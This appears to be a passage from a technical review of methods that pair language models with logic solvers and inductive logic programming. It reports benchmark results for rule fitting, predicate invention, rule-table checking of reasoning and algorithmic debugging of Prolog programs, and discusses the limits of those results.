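The gains nearly disappear on the holdouts. GPT-5.6 Terra fitted 16 more problems with Hypothesis Frontier, but only 3 more of its formulas were exact on new worlds. Grok 4.5 fitted 9 more problems but had 4 fewer exact formulas. This is partly because the extra problems were already hard. On the 300 problems, the model's first formula typically mislabelled 32% of the objects when only Hypothesis Frontier later succeeded, compared with 6% when both methods did.

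Many of the fitted formulas are also very long. Those from GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 256 symbols, and the final shortening step reduced this only to 197. Shortening usually made no difference to the holdout result, but in one exceptional case the program cut a formula from 762 symbols to 16, and it went from failing on all five holdout worlds to being exact on all of them. Every formula that was no longer than the planted one was exact on the holdouts, compared with at most 1.7% of those more than 25 symbols longer. But when two formulas for the same problem were both longer than the planted one, the shorter one did no better. So cutting an overlong rule from 200 symbols to 150 makes it easier to read, but there is no evidence that it makes the rule more likely to be right.

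It isn't clear how much the repairs contribute. They reduced the number of mistakes in 83% to 98% of the wrong formulas, depending on the model, but removed every mistake in only 1% to 8%. The results for DeepSeek V4 Pro on the 300 problems suggest that the feedback to the model matters more. Its first formulas fitted 17.3% of the problems, and symbolic processing raised this to 28.7%. After the second model call, the figure was 55.0%, compared with 31.0% for two calls with the original prompt. The second prompt contained both the repaired formula and its remaining mistakes, so either could explain the increase. Batzoglou didn't test a version that reports mistakes without repairing the formula, which would be much easier to build.

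### Letting the solver go first

A solver may work without the language model. Batzoglou also ran two searches using Z3, a general-purpose solver for logical constraints, allowing 30 minutes for each problem. The generic search tries formulas that begin with a limited number of quantifiers ("every" and "some"). The specialised search first tries formulas of particular forms, such as "everything that x is linked to by R is itself linked to something by S".

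These are the results on the 300 problems, in percent. The last two rows give the average for DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash when Hypothesis Frontier took only the problems the solver failed to fit.

| System | Fits the training worlds | Exact on holdouts | Share of fits that were exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic Z3 search | 41.3 | 14.0 | 34 |
| Specialised Z3 search | 59.7 | 54.3 | 91 |
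| Hypothesis Frontier, DeepSeek V4 Pro | 67.3 | 35.7 | 53 |
| Hypothesis Frontier, Kimi K2.7 Code | 64.7 | 39.0 | 60 |
| Hypothesis Frontier, Gemini 3.5 Flash | 65.3 | 45.3 | 69 |
| Generic search, then Hypothesis Frontier | 69.8 | 33.7 | 48 |
| Specialised search, then Hypothesis Frontier | 77.8 | 61.8 | 79 |

The specialised search fitted fewer problems than the best model-guided runs but found more formulas that were exact on new worlds. However, its templates were built for this benchmark, and one important group of Batzoglou's planted formulas has exactly the "everything linked by R" form that it tries early. The specialised search's 54.3% therefore measures how well a solver does when someone already knows roughly what the answer looks like. The generic search, which lacked that knowledge, scored 14.0%.

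The specialised search and the language model fail on different problems, so the combination in the last row does best. Across 600 attempts with the two models, Hypothesis Frontier and the specialised search both succeeded on 289, only Hypothesis Frontier on 109, and only the specialised search on 69. Running the specialised search first also avoided 46.6% of the model calls, though that figure doesn't include the search's running time.

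Running the generic search first was a worse trade-off. It raised the two models' average fit from 66.3% to 69.8% and cut the number of calls by a quarter, but the share of problems with a formula that was exact on the holdouts fell from 40.5% to 33.7%. When a solver formula fits the training worlds, the workflow accepts it without calling the model. A service that runs a solver first should probably test the solver's rule on a holdout before skipping the model.

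Even the specialised search fitted only 28.1% of the 64 hard problems, while GPT-5.6 Sol with Hypothesis Frontier fitted 89.1%. The gap was much smaller on the holdouts, with 25.0% for the search and 32.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol with Hypothesis Frontier. All the holdout worlds come from the same generator as the training worlds, so nobody knows how either approach would do on rules of another form.

### Having the model invent predicates

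A solver can't find a rule if its predicates can't express one. Suppose the reviewer rejects replies that rely on old sources, and the records give each source's year of publication. Many ILP systems can't compare the year with a cut-off date unless the user supplies a predicate for it. A language model could write one:

```
old_source(X) :- cites(X, S), year(S, Y), Y < 2015.
```

*ADVENT* (Yu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) first runs an ILP search that takes little compute to see whether the existing predicates reveal any general pattern. If they don't, a language model receives five positive and two negative examples and proposes new predicates with names and Prolog definitions. Prolog checks that the definitions run and applies them to examples, and the model receives the results for positives and negatives side by side. After at most three rounds, Aleph learns a rule from the old and new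 predicates. Predicates that led to a successful rule go into a pool, from which the model can reuse them in later tasks.

The test used nine types of poker hand, disguised as trains so that the models would not identify them. Each card became a car, its suit became a shape and its rank became a load number. The disguise seems to have worked, because the model described the data as the familiar train puzzle when asked. When the researchers instead replaced the names of suit and rank with codes such as X₁, the model immediately identified the data as poker, so scrambling predicate names is not always enough to hide a familiar problem.

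Each of seven models tried every type of hand five times, and an attempt counted only if the system learned the correct rule.

| Method | Success |
|---|---|
| Aleph alone | 0 of 9 types |
| Aleph with predicates from a model, untested | 58% |
| The same, with the model criticising its own predicates | 73% |
| The same, with Prolog testing them | 80% |
| Prolog testing, but no pool of earlier predicates | 67% |

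Aleph scored zero because of a small gap in its vocabulary. A pair is two different cards of the same rank, and Aleph had no way to say that two cards are different. The language models included this condition when they defined a predicate for duplicate ranks, and the rule for a pair then needed only that predicate. If a user had given Aleph a test for "different", it might have learned several of the nine rules without a language model. When Aleph could refer to each card by its position in the hand, it learned six of the nine, although the rule for a pair then took ten clauses. The comparison is better evidence that a language model can identify a missing condition than that ILP can't learn poker rules.

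Prolog's tests helped weaker models most. They raised MiMo-V2-Omni's success rate from 31% to 93%, while models that usually wrote good predicates on the first attempt gained little. Self-criticism was less dependable and reduced QwQ-32B's success rate from 62% to 49%. The pool of old predicates was most useful for hands that combine simpler ones, and it raised the success rate for a straight flush from 63% to 94%. For an ordinary flush, the old predicates seem to have been a distraction, since the success rate fell from 100% to 91%.

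All of these predicates are calculations on recorded facts, so this kind of invention can't supply a predicate such as condescending(X).

### Checking the model's reasoning against a table of rules

Learned rules can also catch mistakes while a model is reasoning. If a model writes "this reply gives a dose and no source, and a clinician asked, so reject it", a program with rule C can detect that the conclusion doesn't follow, correct that step, and let the model continue from there.

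Chen and Ma (2026), in *Reason Popper-ly*, tested this idea on stories about families, in which the model must work out how two people are related. They used a table of rules for combining two relations, for example that a father's sister is an aunt. To learn the table, they collected models' reasoning on 200 short stories and gave Popper the steps that led to right answers as positive examples and those that led to wrong answers as negative ones.

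The model then reasons through a new story and names the two earlier steps behind each relation it infers. A program looks up the pair in the table. If the table gives a different relation, the program replaces the step and discards everything after it, and the model continues from the corrected text. If the pair isn't in the table, the program leaves the step unchanged.

The table below gives accuracy on the longest stories, which take 8 to 10 steps. In the middle column, the model only extracts the facts from the story, and a program does all the reasoning with the same table of rules.

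| Model | Model alone | Model extracts, program reasons | Model reasons, program checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 18.7% | 33.5% | 42.5% |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 19.1% | 46.7% | 61.9% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 14.4% | 42.2% | 62.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 56.9% | 66.8% | 71.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 59.9% | 69.5% | 75.1% |

Checking worked better than unaided reasoning for every model at every length. Its lead over having the program do all the reasoning is less certain for the two large models because the reported margins of error overlap. On stories of two or three steps, having the program do all the reasoning worked about as well as checking, or slightly better, for most models.

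The experiment gives little evidence about whether Popper can learn such a table, because Chen and Ma compared the learned entries with a correct table from the benchmark and added any that were missing before the checker used them. Popper also learned only single entries, such as the one for a father's sister, and no general rules. The comparison with unaided reasoning is also uneven, because the unaided model had one attempt while the checked model could rewrite its reasoning several times. A fairer control would let the unaided model try again without the table, or put the table in its prompt, as Zhu and colleagues did with their library of rules.

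The checker also records the type of mistake in each wrong step. The small models often combined two relations wrongly. About three quarters of the mistakes by GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were failures to reverse a relation, such as using "daughter of" where the chain needed "father of". A developer could address that mistake in the prompt.

### Finding the faulty step in a program

When a long program gives a wrong output, the output alone may not show which part to change. In 1982, Ehud Shapiro described algorithmic debugging, a method for finding errors in logic programs. It records every step that led to the result and asks someone who knows the intended meaning whether each step is true. A clause is at fault if all its conditions are true but its conclusion is false. If the program misses a conclusion it should reach, the method looks for the true statement that the program couldn't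 derive.

In *Procedural Refinement by LLM-driven Algorithmic Debugging for ARC-AGI-2*, Qiu, Zou and colleagues (2026) replace that person with a language model. In their system, ABPR, the model writes a Prolog program for a grid puzzle. If the program fails on the examples, a second program records the failed program's steps as a tree, and the model looks for the faulty step and rewrites it.

Suppose a model tries to write the earlier recursive rule about unreliable replies, but produces this:

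```
unreliable(X) :- cites(X, Y), withdrawn(Y).
unreliable(X) :- cites(X, Y), cites(Y, Z), withdrawn(Z).
```

The program works for chains of one or two citations. Now a reply r cites s1, which cites s2, which cites s3, and only s3 is withdrawn. The record of the second clause would be:

```
unreliable(r)
    cites(r, s1)     succeeds
    cites(s1, s2)    succeeds
    withdrawn(s2)    fails
```

If the model is told only that r should have been unreliable, it may add a third clause for chains of three. According to the record, the program stopped at s2 and checked only whether s2 was itself withdrawn. Replacing the second clause with the recursive one fixes the error.

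On the 120 public puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, with two answers allowed per puzzle, Gemini 3 Flash solved 34.0% with its first programs. Ordinary feedback (failed outputs and error messages) raised this to 49.2%, and adding the record of steps raised it to 56.7%. For Gemini 3 Pro, the figures were 31.1%, 43.3% and 53.3%. Results for the full system varied by about one point between runs, so the gains of 7.5 and 10 points from the record of steps are unlikely to be due to chance.

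GPT-5.5 rose from 85.0% to 98.3% (118 of 120 puzzles). There was no comparison run with ordinary feedback alone, so we can't tell how much the record of steps contributed. The method did little for models that wrote poor first programs. Claude Sonnet 4.5, without extended reasoning, rose from 3.8% to 5.0%. When it repaired programs written by Gemini 3 Pro, the score rose from 27.9% to 42.9%, so its poor starting programs limited it more than its ability to repair.

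Another test suggests that some of the benefit of the record of steps depends on using Prolog. On 500 puzzles about patterns in rows of symbols, Qwen3-Coder with ordinary feedback solved 39.6% in Prolog and 81.6% in Python. With the record of steps, it solved 88.6% in Prolog. The record may largely have made up for the model's difficulty with Prolog. All the ARC comparisons used Prolog, so they don't show whether a developer who already works in Python would gain much by switching.

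ABPR also relies on the model's judgement where Shapiro's method relies on someone who knows the right answers. If the model misunderstands the puzzle, it can approve a wrong step and rewrite a correct one. Running the new program on the examples catches these mistakes when they make the output wrong.

### Facts and meanings that the program takes as given

In all of these systems, the program checks whether a rule or a step agrees with the recorded facts. It can't check whether the facts agree with the text they came from. Suppose the model that extracted the facts recorded by mistake that e7 cites a source. Rule C would then fail to reject e7, and a repair program would look for an expansion to cover it. It could arrive at this rule:

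"Reject a reply that gives a layperson a dose if it has no source or is short."

This rule fits all eight replies as recorded, but it would reject every short, properly sourced reply to a layperson about dosage. The program would have replaced the right rule with a wrong one that passes its exact test.

Hypothesis Frontier, ADVENT and the ARC experiments avoid this problem because their facts or grids come from the benchmark. But on the longest family stories, about 30% of the answers were still wrong when GPT-5.4 only extracted the facts and a program applied a correct table. Chen and Ma attribute such failures mainly to mistakes in extracting the facts and connecting them.

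Names can mislead a reader in a similar way. One of the models in ADVENT defined has_consecutive_ranks as five different ranks with the highest four above the lowest. An ace has rank 1 in the data, so the predicate is false for ten, jack, queen, king and ace, which poker players consider consecutive. Aleph learned a second rule from the examples to cover those hands. Someone who read only the first rule and trusted the name would think it already covered them.

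A service can check both links by hand if it checks only selected cases. Whenever a program repairs a rule, it can list the replies whose labels prompted the change, and someone can read them in full. For e7, that person would find that the reply has no source, and would correct the record and leave rule C unchanged. For an invented predicate, two people can label a sample of replies from the predicate's name alone and compare their labels with what the definition returns.
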